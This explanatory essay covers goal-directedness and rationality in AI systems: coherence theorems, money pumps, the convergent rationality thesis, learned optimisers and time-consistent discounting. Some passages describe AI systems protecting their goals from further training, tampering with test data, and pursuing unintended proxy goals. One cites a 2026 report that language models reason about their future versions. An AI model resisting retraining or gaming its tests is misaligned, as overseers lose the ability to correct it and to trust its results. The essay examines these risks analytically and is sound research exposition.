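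Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to separate the effect of the digits from a real liking for chocolate. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and a person may change their mind when someone argues with them.

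This is the weakest step, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. An explanation can contain more information than a policy and still be the shortest way to generate that policy. The shortest program that plays like the minimax player in tic-tac-toe is probably the minimax algorithm with its scores for wins and losses, and surely not a table that lists a move for every board and set of rules. If human behaviour also comes from something like goals and planning, its simplest description may include those goals.

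The problem of reversed goals remains even if the conjecture is false, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Simplicity therefore gives us almost no reason to think the woman likes cake rather than salad.

The difference would matter to anyone who built a machine to serve her. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how far such a machine might fall short of the best possible outcome. Whatever the machine does, she might have a reward function for which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

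This is awkward for Krueger because any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, so a sceptic can always redescribe a flaw as a preference. It is just as awkward for Shah, because one can also redescribe a success as a failure. If we can't tell what a system's goal is, we can't tell how well the system is pursuing it.

Shah can avoid this problem in a way that Krueger can't. His definition concerns what would *best* achieve a goal, so it only covers planners that pick the best option, which excludes the hopeless salad lover by stipulation. We can also measure part of what we mean by competence by counting how often a system wins, without settling whether it wants to. But the stipulation is wrong about someone who smokes every day, wishes she could quit and regrets each cigarette. It assumes that she always does what best achieves her goals, which implies that she wants to smoke.

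### Inferring goals and flaws together

Krueger believed that in practice we can identify goal-directed agents and work out how rational or biased they are. He pointed out to Shah that some of Shah's own research suggested this.

One method is to list the likely flaws in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), the source of the smoker example, models agents that may have false beliefs and may be time-inconsistent. The time-inconsistent agents multiply the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where a larger *k* means more impatience. If *k* = 1 and each step is one day, $100 now is worth 100 to the agent and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so it takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.23 and $110 in 31 days about 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes,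 it changes its mind and takes the $100.

Some of these agents are naive and don't foresee such changes of mind, while others are sophisticated and do. Evans and colleagues placed both kinds on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. A naive agent that prefers the café takes the shortest route there, which passes the second donut branch, and gives in to temptation. Its path would make no sense for an agent that only wanted a donut, because the first branch is closer to the starting point. A sophisticated agent with the same tastes takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donuts.

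The model infers an agent's goals from its path. It calculates how likely each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness would be to produce that path, then updates the probability of each combination accordingly. For the naive agent's walk, the model infers that the agent is either very random or naive. If the agent is naive, it must like the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to have resisted them.

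In a harder test, an agent ate donuts on two walks and reached the café on one, by the long route. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. In a model without time inconsistency, the inferred preference was for donuts, and the café visit could be explained only as random error. Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the agent preferred the café.

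The two percentages measure different things, since one is a model's confidence and the other is the share of people who gave an answer. The 54% also has a margin of error of seven points, so it is hard to distinguish from an even split. Still, if people had judged only by where the agent ate most often, far more would have chosen donuts. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area and had gone to the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of its path. Participants without this information were more likely to suggest a false belief or a different preference.

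Evans and colleagues avoid the problem of reversed goals because their list of possible agents doesn't include any that systematically pick the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely, and no amount of observation could establish them. They infer that people share many such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's mistakes.

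Psychologists have catalogued human biases for decades, so a researcher can write a plausible list of them, but nobody has a comparable list for an unfamiliar machine. If the list used for a machine omits its flaw, the method will attribute the flaw's effects to strange tastes, false beliefs or randomness, and may get the goal wrong.

Watching an agent in more situations can help us choose among possible explanations of its behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player holds a very strong hand. Her opponent could beat it with only one possible pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judged from the odds that she would probably win. Or perhaps she hopes to seduce him by letting him win, and took his confidence to mean that he had the better hand. Suppose she then sees his cards and they are worse than hers. She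 will call if she wants the money and fold if she wants to lose.

However, a player who wants to lose and always picks the wrong action for that goal will also call. No further situation can distinguish her from a player who wants to win and picks the right action, because her reversed goal and her wrong choices always cancel out. Similarly, reversing the rules of tic-tac-toe can distinguish a player that adapts from a lookup table, but not a player that tries to win from one that tries to lose and fails.

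Looking inside the agent might settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote two short programs for the poker player. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who read the programs could tell which player wanted the money, provided the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented it. Brains have no such labels, and researchers who probe the internals of neural networks must also establish what those internals represent.

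Sometimes there may be no fact about whether an agent is pursuing one goal well or the opposite goal badly. A minimax program could store wins as −1 and losses as +1 and always choose the move with the lowest score. It would win as often as before, and hardly anyone would say that it was trying to lose. The two explanations seem to differ only in notation for a program like this, although the difference is real for a woman who would be happier with salad.

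Engineers can tell ordinary flaws from goals more easily if they can alter the system. If they corrected Shallow Green so that it treated its knights as interchangeable, it would win some endgames it now loses. That would be good evidence that it had been playing to win and that its treatment of the knights was a mistake. If a correction made a system start pursuing something else, the engineers would probably have changed its goal. They can run this test only after they have found the flaw.

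## The case that capable agents become rational

According to the convergent rationality thesis, AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, so an agent that is competent but irrational today may not stay irrational. Krueger illustrated the idea with a program that learns to label pictures. The program could reach perfect accuracy by tampering with its test data, but it doesn't. On a strong version of the thesis, it would start to tamper if it had enough capacity and its training pushed hard enough for accuracy, even though nobody had designed it to pursue any goal beyond labeling the next picture.

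Krueger suspected that this version was wrong, but he set it out because he thought many disagreements among safety researchers arose from differences in how seriously they took it. If it is true, developers can't rely on gaps in a system's reasoning to keep the system under control, because the gaps will tend to close.

People may also build goal-directed agents on purpose. Someone who wants a cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, has a reason to build a machine that pursues one. Shah considered this the real reason to expect such agents, and gave Google Maps as an example of a useful system to which the thesis wouldn't apply. Krueger agreed that deliberate construction was the larger source of risk, but he wanted to keep this claim separate from the thesis. People could avoid the danger by agreeing not to build such agents if deliberate construction were the only route, but if the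 thesis is true, every developer could keep to that agreement in good faith and one of them could still end up with a goal-directed agent.

One commenter on Krueger's post compared all the ways an AI system could be motivated to a flat plain, on which a system might drift in any direction. Supporters of the thesis think the plain slopes towards the pursuit of goals, so they have to explain why systems would drift that way.

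### Paying to go in circles

Other agents could push a system towards rationality by exploiting its inconsistent preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the dangers of advanced AI, makes this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). He uses an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose.

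Suppose a taxi between any two of these cities costs $40, and being in the city she prefers is always worth much more than that to her. The money pump that cost the tea drinker three pennies will work on her too. She will pay to go from San Francisco to Berkeley, then to San Jose, then back to San Francisco, and end up $120 poorer.

Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because some other strategy does strictly better. She could have stayed at home and kept her $120. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would have prevented this loss. On this argument, a sufficiently capable machine wouldn't do things that are plainly worse for it than some alternative, so its preferences must be consistent enough for us to describe it as maximising expected utility.

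But a traveller who looks ahead can avoid going in circles without changing her preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws this kind of problem as a tree of choices, which the agent can work through from the end. Suppose she knows that the driver will offer her these three rides and no others. If she got to San Jose, she would take the last ride, because she prefers San Francisco to San Jose. So if she went on from Berkeley, she would end up in San Francisco, which she likes less than Berkeley, with $80 less than if she had stayed. She therefore takes only the first ride and stays in Berkeley.

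Her preferences are still circular, but she has paid only once, for something she wanted. The simple money pump works on an agent that can't foresee the next offer, or that faces an endless series of offers and so has no last one to reason back from. This is a problem for the argument, because capable agents are the most likely to look ahead.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Shah agreed that we should expect a powerful agent to look to us as if it maximised expected utility. He denied that this tells us anything about what the agent will do, and he had a short proof. Take any agent, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action it could take next. Define

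*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

A function can award 1 point for each step at which the action taken matches what the agent would do. The agent then scores 100 over a hundred steps, and a policy that ever acts differently scores less. The agent therefore maximises this function perfectly, whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann used nearly the same trick to build one of their useless explanations of a person's behaviour.

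The proof needs a small change if the agent can switch itself off. An agent that would switch itself off at step 10 scores 10, but if it refused, it would lose one point and could then collect up to ninety more. The function must therefore award no points after the first action that differs from what the agent would have done.

The traveller's round trip maximises a function like this, since she may have wanted a tour that ended at home. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that people often want round trips. An airline that sells someone a flight to Paris and another one home is not exploiting them with a money pump. A robot that twitches at random also maximises such a function, and nobody can exploit it because it isn't trying to keep anything.

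Shah also considered a world without chance, in which a machine could foresee exactly where each action would lead. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern gambles, so in that world their theorem would require little more than transitive preferences. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent machine would be just as dangerous there must have a reason that doesn't depend on the theorem.

The proof covers every behaviour because it lets utilities depend on whole histories. If an agent's values concern only the final state, some behaviour no longer fits them. John Wentworth and David Lorell show this for a very simple world in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). Suppose an agent ends in state X when it could have reached Y, and from another starting point ends in Y when it could have reached X. No ranking that puts one state above the other makes both choices right. If the agent's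 choices contain no such reversals or longer cycles, the final states can be ranked so that the agent always ends in the highest-ranked state it can reach.

This answers Shah only if the agent cares about where things end up, which needs a separate argument. Training may provide one. If developers score a system on its results, running in circles wastes time and lowers its score, so training will tend to remove that behavior. But then the scoring explains why the system cares about results, and the theorem adds only that its choices among them will be consistent.

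### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, checked the theorems that safety researchers usually cite. He found that none of them shows that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The theorem doesn't involve losing money. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses. For example, a man who gives a 60% probability to rain and a 60% probability to no rain will pay 60 pence for a bet that returns £1 if it rains, and another 60 pence for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't. He spends £1.20 and gets £1 back whatever the weather. But these arguments constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The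 complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks capable agents could do without the completeness axiom. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

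Gaps seem to leave an agent open to a different pump, which Thornley traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The woman could swap the egg for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. She could then swap the album for a slightly chipped egg, since she doesn't prefer the album to the chipped egg. She would end up with a chipped egg in place of a perfect one.

However, her preferences don't require her to accept both swaps. She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. After giving up the perfect egg for the album, she refuses to trade the album for the chipped egg.

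Thornley shows that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose the rule did force her to take C when she preferred B. It would have to exclude B because she liked B less than A, which she had turned down earlier. By transitivity, she would also like C less than A. Everything on offer at the second stage would then be worse than A, and since she knew what was coming, she would have taken A at the start.

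In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson collected more elaborate money pumps for the other axioms. According to Thornley, they all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences have gaps.

Thornley seems to be right about the theorems. An agent that follows his rule can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable, as long as it remembers what it has turned down. But this leaves open whether capable agents will have such gaps. Someone might build the gaps in deliberately, which Thornley has considered as a way to make agents safer.

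Even if an agent had complete preferences, that wouldn't tell us how it makes decisions. As Jesse Clifton and a co-author point out, arguments from dominated strategies only show that a sensible agent behaves *as if* it had probabilities and utilities, not that it writes them down or calculates with them. The table that plays perfect tic-tac-toe could behave this way without reasoning at all.

### A push towards coherence

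Shah's proof shows that any behaviour could belong to a coherent agent. Grace thinks the thesis can still hold, because a reason to become more coherent could make agents more likely to behave in some ways than others, even if it rules no behaviour out.

She adds that an observer may be able to make sense of an agent's behaviour even when the agent is incoherent. Her example is an assistant that arranges a gym membership for its user. It accepts an offer of $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 for a membership with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a gym with morning classes that she can't attend.

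One could invent a preference that explains this, such as a fondness for talking to salespeople. But suppose the assistant really wants its user to have a gym membership, preferably a better one, and more money, and weighs these goals inconsistently when it compares offers. It then wastes money that it would prefer her to keep, which gives it a reason to change.

Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying themselves where they are. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither will let the car move. A passer-by would see no difference, but the second car will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

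An incoherent agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. The trading experiments that Arkes and colleagues reviewed are a small example of self-correction, since most participants stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds of losing money.

An agent that corrects its inconsistent preferences will probably keep much the same goals and waste less in pursuing them, rather than turn into Shah's twitching robot. Suppose it is willing to trade anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. Grace expects it to settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, rather than develop a wish for one exact sequence of trades. If it used to give fifteen blue balls for a red one and then trade the red one back for ten, it will stop losing five blue balls each time. That makes it better at pursuing its goals, and so more goal-directed in Shah's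 sense.

This is a good answer to the proof, but Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and are still incoherent in some well-known problems about gambles. A system with nothing like preferences inside it may have no reason of its own to change, though its makers may have reason to change it. Grace also isn't sure that a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. The traveller, for example, would have to give up one of her three preferences, and she has no consistent ranking to help her decide which.

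### Agents that repair themselves

Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would make themselves more rational. He assumed that such a system has goals that it pursues by acting in the world. If it can rewrite its own program, it will judge each change by whether it helps achieve those goals, and clearer preferences and better reasoning usually help. He expected systems to express their goals as utility functions and then protect those functions from modification.

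A reader of Krueger's post, who goes by dxu, described how even an incurable mistake could disappear in this way. Imagine an agent that is perfectly rational except that its designers have made it certain that 51 is prime. By Bayes' rule, its probability for this after seeing some evidence *E* is

P(prime | *E*) = P(*E* | prime) × 1 ÷ [P(*E* | prime) × 1 + P(*E* | not prime) × 0] = 1,

so no evidence that it considers possible can ever change its mind. Now suppose it builds a successor. It sees no need to install the belief, because it thinks any intelligent agent could work out for itself that 51 is prime. The successor does the arithmetic, finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and doesn't share the error.

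This repair is accidental, though, because the first agent never notices its mistake. If it asks its successor about 51, it will conclude that the successor is broken and may try to fix it. The mistake would also survive if the agent copied itself, which is easy for software.

An agent that redesigns itself may remove preferences as well as flaws. In another of dxu's examples, a machine that wants to make paperclips also hates the idea of anyone printing a certain long string of characters. The string is very unlikely to appear by chance, and the only plausible reason for anyone to print it would be to threaten the machine after finding this dislike in its utility function. The machine therefore does better to build a successor that doesn't mind the string, even though the dislike was not irrational.

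The example most relevant to Krueger's doubts involves causal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that causes the best results. Suppose an agent that follows this theory is stranded in a desert, and a driver who is an excellent judge of character offers it a lift for $100, to be paid on arrival. Once in town, the agent would only lose money by paying, so it wouldn't pay. The driver knows this and leaves it in the desert. An agent that expects to meet such drivers has a reason to change itself into the kind of agent that pays, and dxu says that causal agents will not build successors that reason as they do.

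Krueger had learned from another researcher that this kind of reform has a limit. If the driver judged the agent's character yesterday, nothing the agent does to itself today can affect that judgement. The causal agent therefore has no reason, by its own standard, to become an agent that pays that driver, even though an agent that had always followed the better theory would pay.

This fits an analogy Krueger drew with infinite numbers. If you start at 0 and keep adding 1, you can pass any finite number, but you never reach ω, the first number larger than all of them. To get to ω + 1, you have to start at ω. Similarly, an agent might keep making itself more rational but never reach a level it could only have had from the start. The analogy treats rationality as a single scale, which Krueger said it isn't, and it doesn't prove that real systems face such limits. He also thought random changes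 and competition between systems might push them past barriers they would never cross on their own.

Another commenter thought some flaws would survive in a new form. An agent that at every moment cares only about the next hour would build a successor that cares only about the first hour after its creation. Long after that hour, the successor might control the universe and be spending all its resources on trying to travel back in time and on the possibility that its clock was wrong. Krueger replied that an agent that cares only about its current decision probably wouldn't build a successor except by accident.

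The strongest objection, which dxu largely conceded, is that all of dxu's agents are nearly perfect reasoners with one added flaw, and other agents may not behave like them. Krueger similarly thought that Omohundro had assumed an AI that was already rational enough to want to improve. The program that labels pictures has no plans and no reason to think about its own design, so this argument gives us no reason to expect it to ever tamper with its test.

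### Training that produces planners

Training might turn a system into a planner even if it does not aim to improve itself. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that itself searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score well on some internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek *mesa*, "below", because it searches one level below the training process. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but is not a mesa-optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

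Search can be a compact way to store good behaviour. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up a lot of space, while a program that can solve any maze may be short. Most training methods favour simple solutions to some degree, so a system might learn to solve mazes in general even if its developers trained it on only one.

Search is also useful when situations vary a great deal, and Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit cuts the number of remaining candidates in half. Training has *P* bits to spend, and the network will face *N* kinds of situation that each require completely different behaviour. Giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f*(*x*). Training spends the rest on tuning the network's behaviour directly, but has to divide it among all *N* situations. The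 total for each situation is

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

The last term isn't divided by *N*, because the network can use its full search ability in every situation. Suppose *P* is 100 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With one situation, the best value of *x* is 0.5, and direct tuning adds 99.75 bits. With ten situations, the best *x* is 5, and tuning adds 7.5 bits. With twenty, the best *x* is 10, and all 100 bits go into making the network better at searching.

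Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, and they give several reasons why training might not produce planners. Searching doesn't help in a game like tic-tac-toe, which has simple rules for perfect play. Developers have usually used far more computing power to train a network than to run it, which favours working out quick rules of thumb during training over planning at run time. A penalty for slow answers has the same effect. Training also improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed planner may perform no better than a network with no planner, so training might never produce a complete one.

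They offered no experiments. In 2019 they expected such planners mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They said it would be hard to tell whether a given network was such a planner, partly because nobody had a precise definition of an optimiser.

Krueger thought the argument was broadly correct, although he doubted the general thesis. Shah granted that the argument was one way the thesis could be true even if nobody built a goal-directed agent on purpose. The argument seems stronger than the other two because the agent doesn't need to start out rational and nobody needs to exploit the agent.

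But it leads to only a limited kind of rationality. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might head for the red objects and plan its route to them perfectly. Such an agent is good at means-end reasoning, but it may still have a narrow hypothesis space or fail to stick to its plans. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Shah had the same doubt about his program that searched for actions beginning with A.

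### Built-in limits that gave way

Krueger recalled a learning system that had no memory but had found a way to store information in its surroundings. Other commenters traced a similar case to OpenAI's post about Roboschool, a set of simulated robots. The network that controlled one robot had no internal state, so it could not carry information from one moment to the next. OpenAI's researchers believed that the robot sometimes used its arms to store information. This could work if the network received the position of the arms as input, because it could set them one way and read them a moment later. The example is suggestive, but it is the researchers' interpretation of what they saw.

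Experiments on short-sighted learning provide better evidence. When a commenter asked Krueger for a case of a system that had the chance to tamper and didn't take it, he cited his own work. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learning systems start to change the data they will later face. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a system's performance, and hidden if the system's learning algorithm wouldn't discover that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience.

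In their simplest test, a program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero. The best guess for the current step is always zero. However, if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the program's average squared error now but reduces its error later. A program that minimizes only its current error should never make that guess.

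The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

The agent gets half a point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever it did on the previous step. But it loses half a point at every step if it always defects, and gets 0 if it always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the reward for the current step, so the agent ought to defect. An agent that mostly cooperated failed the test, because it was behaving as though future rewards mattered.

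Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests, which supports what Krueger had said about them. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and checks on them at regular intervals. At each check, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the top fifth and slightly alters settings such as how fast they learn. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the tests, even though each one still learned only from its present reward.

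This is partly because the outer process picks learners by their results after several steps, when the benefits of past cooperation have arrived. The researchers confirmed this with a different outer process, which added up the rewards over each interval and produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

But population-based training produced some cooperation even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating on the previous step too. It therefore tends to score 0, while a habitual defector tends to score −1/2. A process that compares their latest scores can therefore favour cooperators without looking ahead.

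The researchers found the same effect in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer process. If the agent had cooperated and defected equally often on the previous move, its estimates would average 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would defect. In 10 of 30 runs, it mostly cooperated, with both estimates hovering around −0.07. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent a made-up memory of losing half a point by defecting after a defection and started it in the cooperation state. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

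Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment mostly prevented these failures, because the benefit of one learner's sacrifice went to whichever learner came next. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary algorithms, although with ten learners and one-step intervals, it still occurred as much as 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. Rotating the learners didn't help here.

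The researchers built this simulation so that recommendations would change the users, then tested whether the training method made those changes larger. It did so only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and below that level it made the changes smaller. The result also depended on starting with a fairly even mix of users and having that mix change faster than users' interests.

This gives the thesis some support, since only the more competent recommenders exploited the opportunity. However, the short-sighted algorithms in the first two tests stopped behaving short-sightedly mainly because the researchers added a second process that selected among them, not because the algorithms became more capable. This may be just as worrying for a developer, because population-based training looks like a routine way to improve performance, and the measure of success stayed the same throughout.

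Language models may also sometimes look beyond their current task. According to *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* (2026), there is evidence that they sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect later versions, which in some cases they describe as future versions of themselves. A model that reasons this way might try to protect its goals from further training, whether or not those goals are good.

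## Limited planning horizons and plans that change

Krueger and Shah came closest to agreeing about agents with limited planning horizons. Shah saw nothing irrational in Krueger's system with a million-year horizon, so Krueger asked about horizons of 10^-8 seconds or even zero.

Shah said a system with a horizon of zero would never do anything, so it was "basically a rock". Krueger had meant a system that considers only the reward for its current action, which does act. Shah then called this system rational and competently goal-directed too. He attributed short horizons to odd preferences, like those of the athlete who wants only one Olympic medal, or of someone who wants ice cream in the next half hour but does not care much about it after that.

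Shah also pointed out that a preference for early rewards can count as a preference about the state of the world if that state includes the current time. Krueger objected that an agent has no direct access to the time and can only infer it from what it has observed. Shah replied that an athlete likewise can only infer whether she has already won a medal.

Krueger also gave the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. As he understood it, versions of AIXI with a finite horizon have time-inconsistent preferences, even though they can in effect tell the time from their complete record of the past. Shah then realised that he and Krueger had been picturing different agents. Shah's agent cared about the next five seconds, so two seconds later it cared about the remaining three, and eventually it cared about nothing. Krueger's agent had a rolling horizon, so it always cared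 about the next five seconds. Shah agreed that such an agent has time-inconsistent preferences, and said it seemed "both less rational and less competently goal-directed" to him.

This did not settle the matter in Krueger's favour, because he needed a flaw that makes an agent less rational without making it less competent, and Shah thought a rolling horizon would do both. Who is right depends on how much a rolling horizon reduces an agent's competence.

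### When plans stay the same

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, had already worked out which agents keep to their plans. Their agent receives a reward *r*(*t*) at each time step *t*. At step *k*, it chooses the plan with the highest value of

*d*(*k*, *k*) × *r*(*k*) + *d*(*k*, *k* + 1) × *r*(*k* + 1) + *d*(*k*, *k* + 2) × *r*(*k* + 2) + …

Here *d*(*k*, *t*) is the weight that the agent at step *k* gives to a reward arriving at step *t*. The agent's discount vector for a step is the list of weights it uses at that step. Economists have traditionally assumed that a weight depends only on how far off the reward is. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and let the agent's discounting change with its age, since people seem to become less short-sighted as they get older.

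They prove that an agent's plans are stable in every environment exactly when each later discount vector is a rescaling of the first. That is, for every step *k* there must be a positive number *a*(*k*) such that

*d*(*k*, *t*) = *a*(*k*) × *d*(1, *t*) for every *t* from *k* onwards.

Rescaling all of an agent's weights doesn't change which plan is best. If the agent doubles them, for example, the value of every plan also doubles. Any other change in the weights can reverse the agent's preference between two rewards. Suppose that at step 1 an agent is indifferent between a small reward at step 10 and a larger one at step 20. If the ratio between its weights for those two steps has changed by step 5, it will no longer be indifferent. We could then adjust one of the rewards slightly, so that at step 1 the agent prefers one reward and at step 5 it prefers the other. Its plans are therefore stable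 only if the ratio between any two weights never changes.

We can use this condition to check the common ways of discounting:

| Discounting rule | Weight at step *k* for a reward at step *t* | Stable plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to a set date, 0 afterwards | Yes |
| Rolling horizon | 1 for the next *H* steps, 0 afterwards | No |
| Geometric | *g*^*t*, with *g* between 0 and 1 | Yes |
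| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + *κ*(*t* − *k*)) | No |

A fixed lifetime passes the test because the weights depend only on the date. An agent that cares about steps 1 to 10 gives step 7 a weight of 1 and step 11 a weight of 0, no matter which step it is on. A rolling horizon of two steps fails the test. At step 1, the agent gives step 2 a weight of 1 and step 3 a weight of 0. At step 2, it gives both steps a weight of 1, and no rescaling can turn 1 and 0 into 1 and 1.

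So Shah and Krueger were each right about the agent they had in mind. Shah's ice cream example is ambiguous in the same way as Krueger's horizon. It could describe someone who wants ice cream before three o'clock, which is a fixed deadline, or someone who at every moment wants ice cream within the next half hour, which is a rolling horizon. The argument about clocks did not matter, because Lattimore and Hutter's agents remember their whole history and so always know what step it is.

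The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on delay, geometric discounting is the only stable rule. At step 2, every future reward is one step closer than it was at step 1. By the theorem, the rule is stable only if this shift multiplies all the weights by the same number, so each extra step of delay must shrink a weight by the same factor.

An agent that cares only about its current reward, as some safety proposals recommend, technically fails the test, because it gives step 2 a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 2. But at step 1 it had no preference about what would happen at step 2, so it had no plan to abandon. Shah's view that this agent is rational therefore seems defensible. An agent with a rolling horizon of two steps, however, can make a plan at one step and abandon it at the next.

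### An agent that never collects

Lattimore and Hutter imagine an environment in which an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, approaching 1.

An agent with a rolling horizon of two steps compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At the next step it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 a step later, and waits again. Because the next reward is always larger, the agent keeps planning to collect at the next step but never does, so it earns nothing, the worst possible result.

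A geometric discounter with a factor of 0.9 does much better. At the start, it values its options like this:

| Collect at | Reward | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Second step | 2/3 | 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 |
| Third step | 3/4 | 0.9² × 3/4 = 0.6075 |
| Fourth step | 4/5 | 0.9³ × 4/5 ≈ 0.583 |

The agent plans to collect at the third step, and its plan is the same when it gets there. Collecting is then worth 0.75, while waiting for the next reward is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

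A longer rolling horizon wouldn't help. If Krueger's system planned a million years ahead, it would always plan to collect at the end of that period, and the end would keep moving away, so it would never collect. A system with a fixed lifetime of a million years would also wait until the end, but it would then collect. An observer would have to wait a million years to see the two systems behave differently.

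Stable plans do not guarantee success either. An agent that doesn't discount gives every step a weight of 1, so it passes the test. But in this environment it can always do better by waiting one more step, so it has no best time to collect. Lattimore and Hutter allow agents like this only in environments where rewards fade over time.

### Agents that foresee their own changes of mind

The agent that never collects is naive, because it assumes that it will carry out its plans. Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows how its weights will change. It treats its future selves as other players in a game, each of whom controls a single action. It looks for a pattern of choices in which no self would gain by being the only one to deviate. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a pattern always exists in their setting.

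Suppose the agent with the two-step horizon reasons about what its next self will do. If its next self will collect, it should wait, because a larger reward will arrive within its horizon. If its next self will wait, it should collect now, because any later reward will fall outside its horizon. The selves must therefore alternate, collecting at either the odd steps or the even steps. The self at the first step prefers the even pattern, which gives 2/3 rather than 1/2, so it waits once. The agent's preferences are as inconsistent as before, but it now gets 2/3 instead of nothing.

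However, the selves have to settle on the same pattern, and different patterns can yield different amounts of reward. Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little research on how the selves would choose, and thought this was another reason to build agents with stable discounting.

An agent with foresight also gives up plans that it can't trust itself to carry out. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward at once or go on to a second choice. By its present weights, the immediate reward is worth 8 and the best way of continuing is worth 9. But its weights will change, and at the second choice it would pick an option that it now values at only 5. A naive agent continues and ends up with the 5, while a self-aware agent takes the 8. The self-aware agent would still give up a little reward to bind its later self to the better plan.

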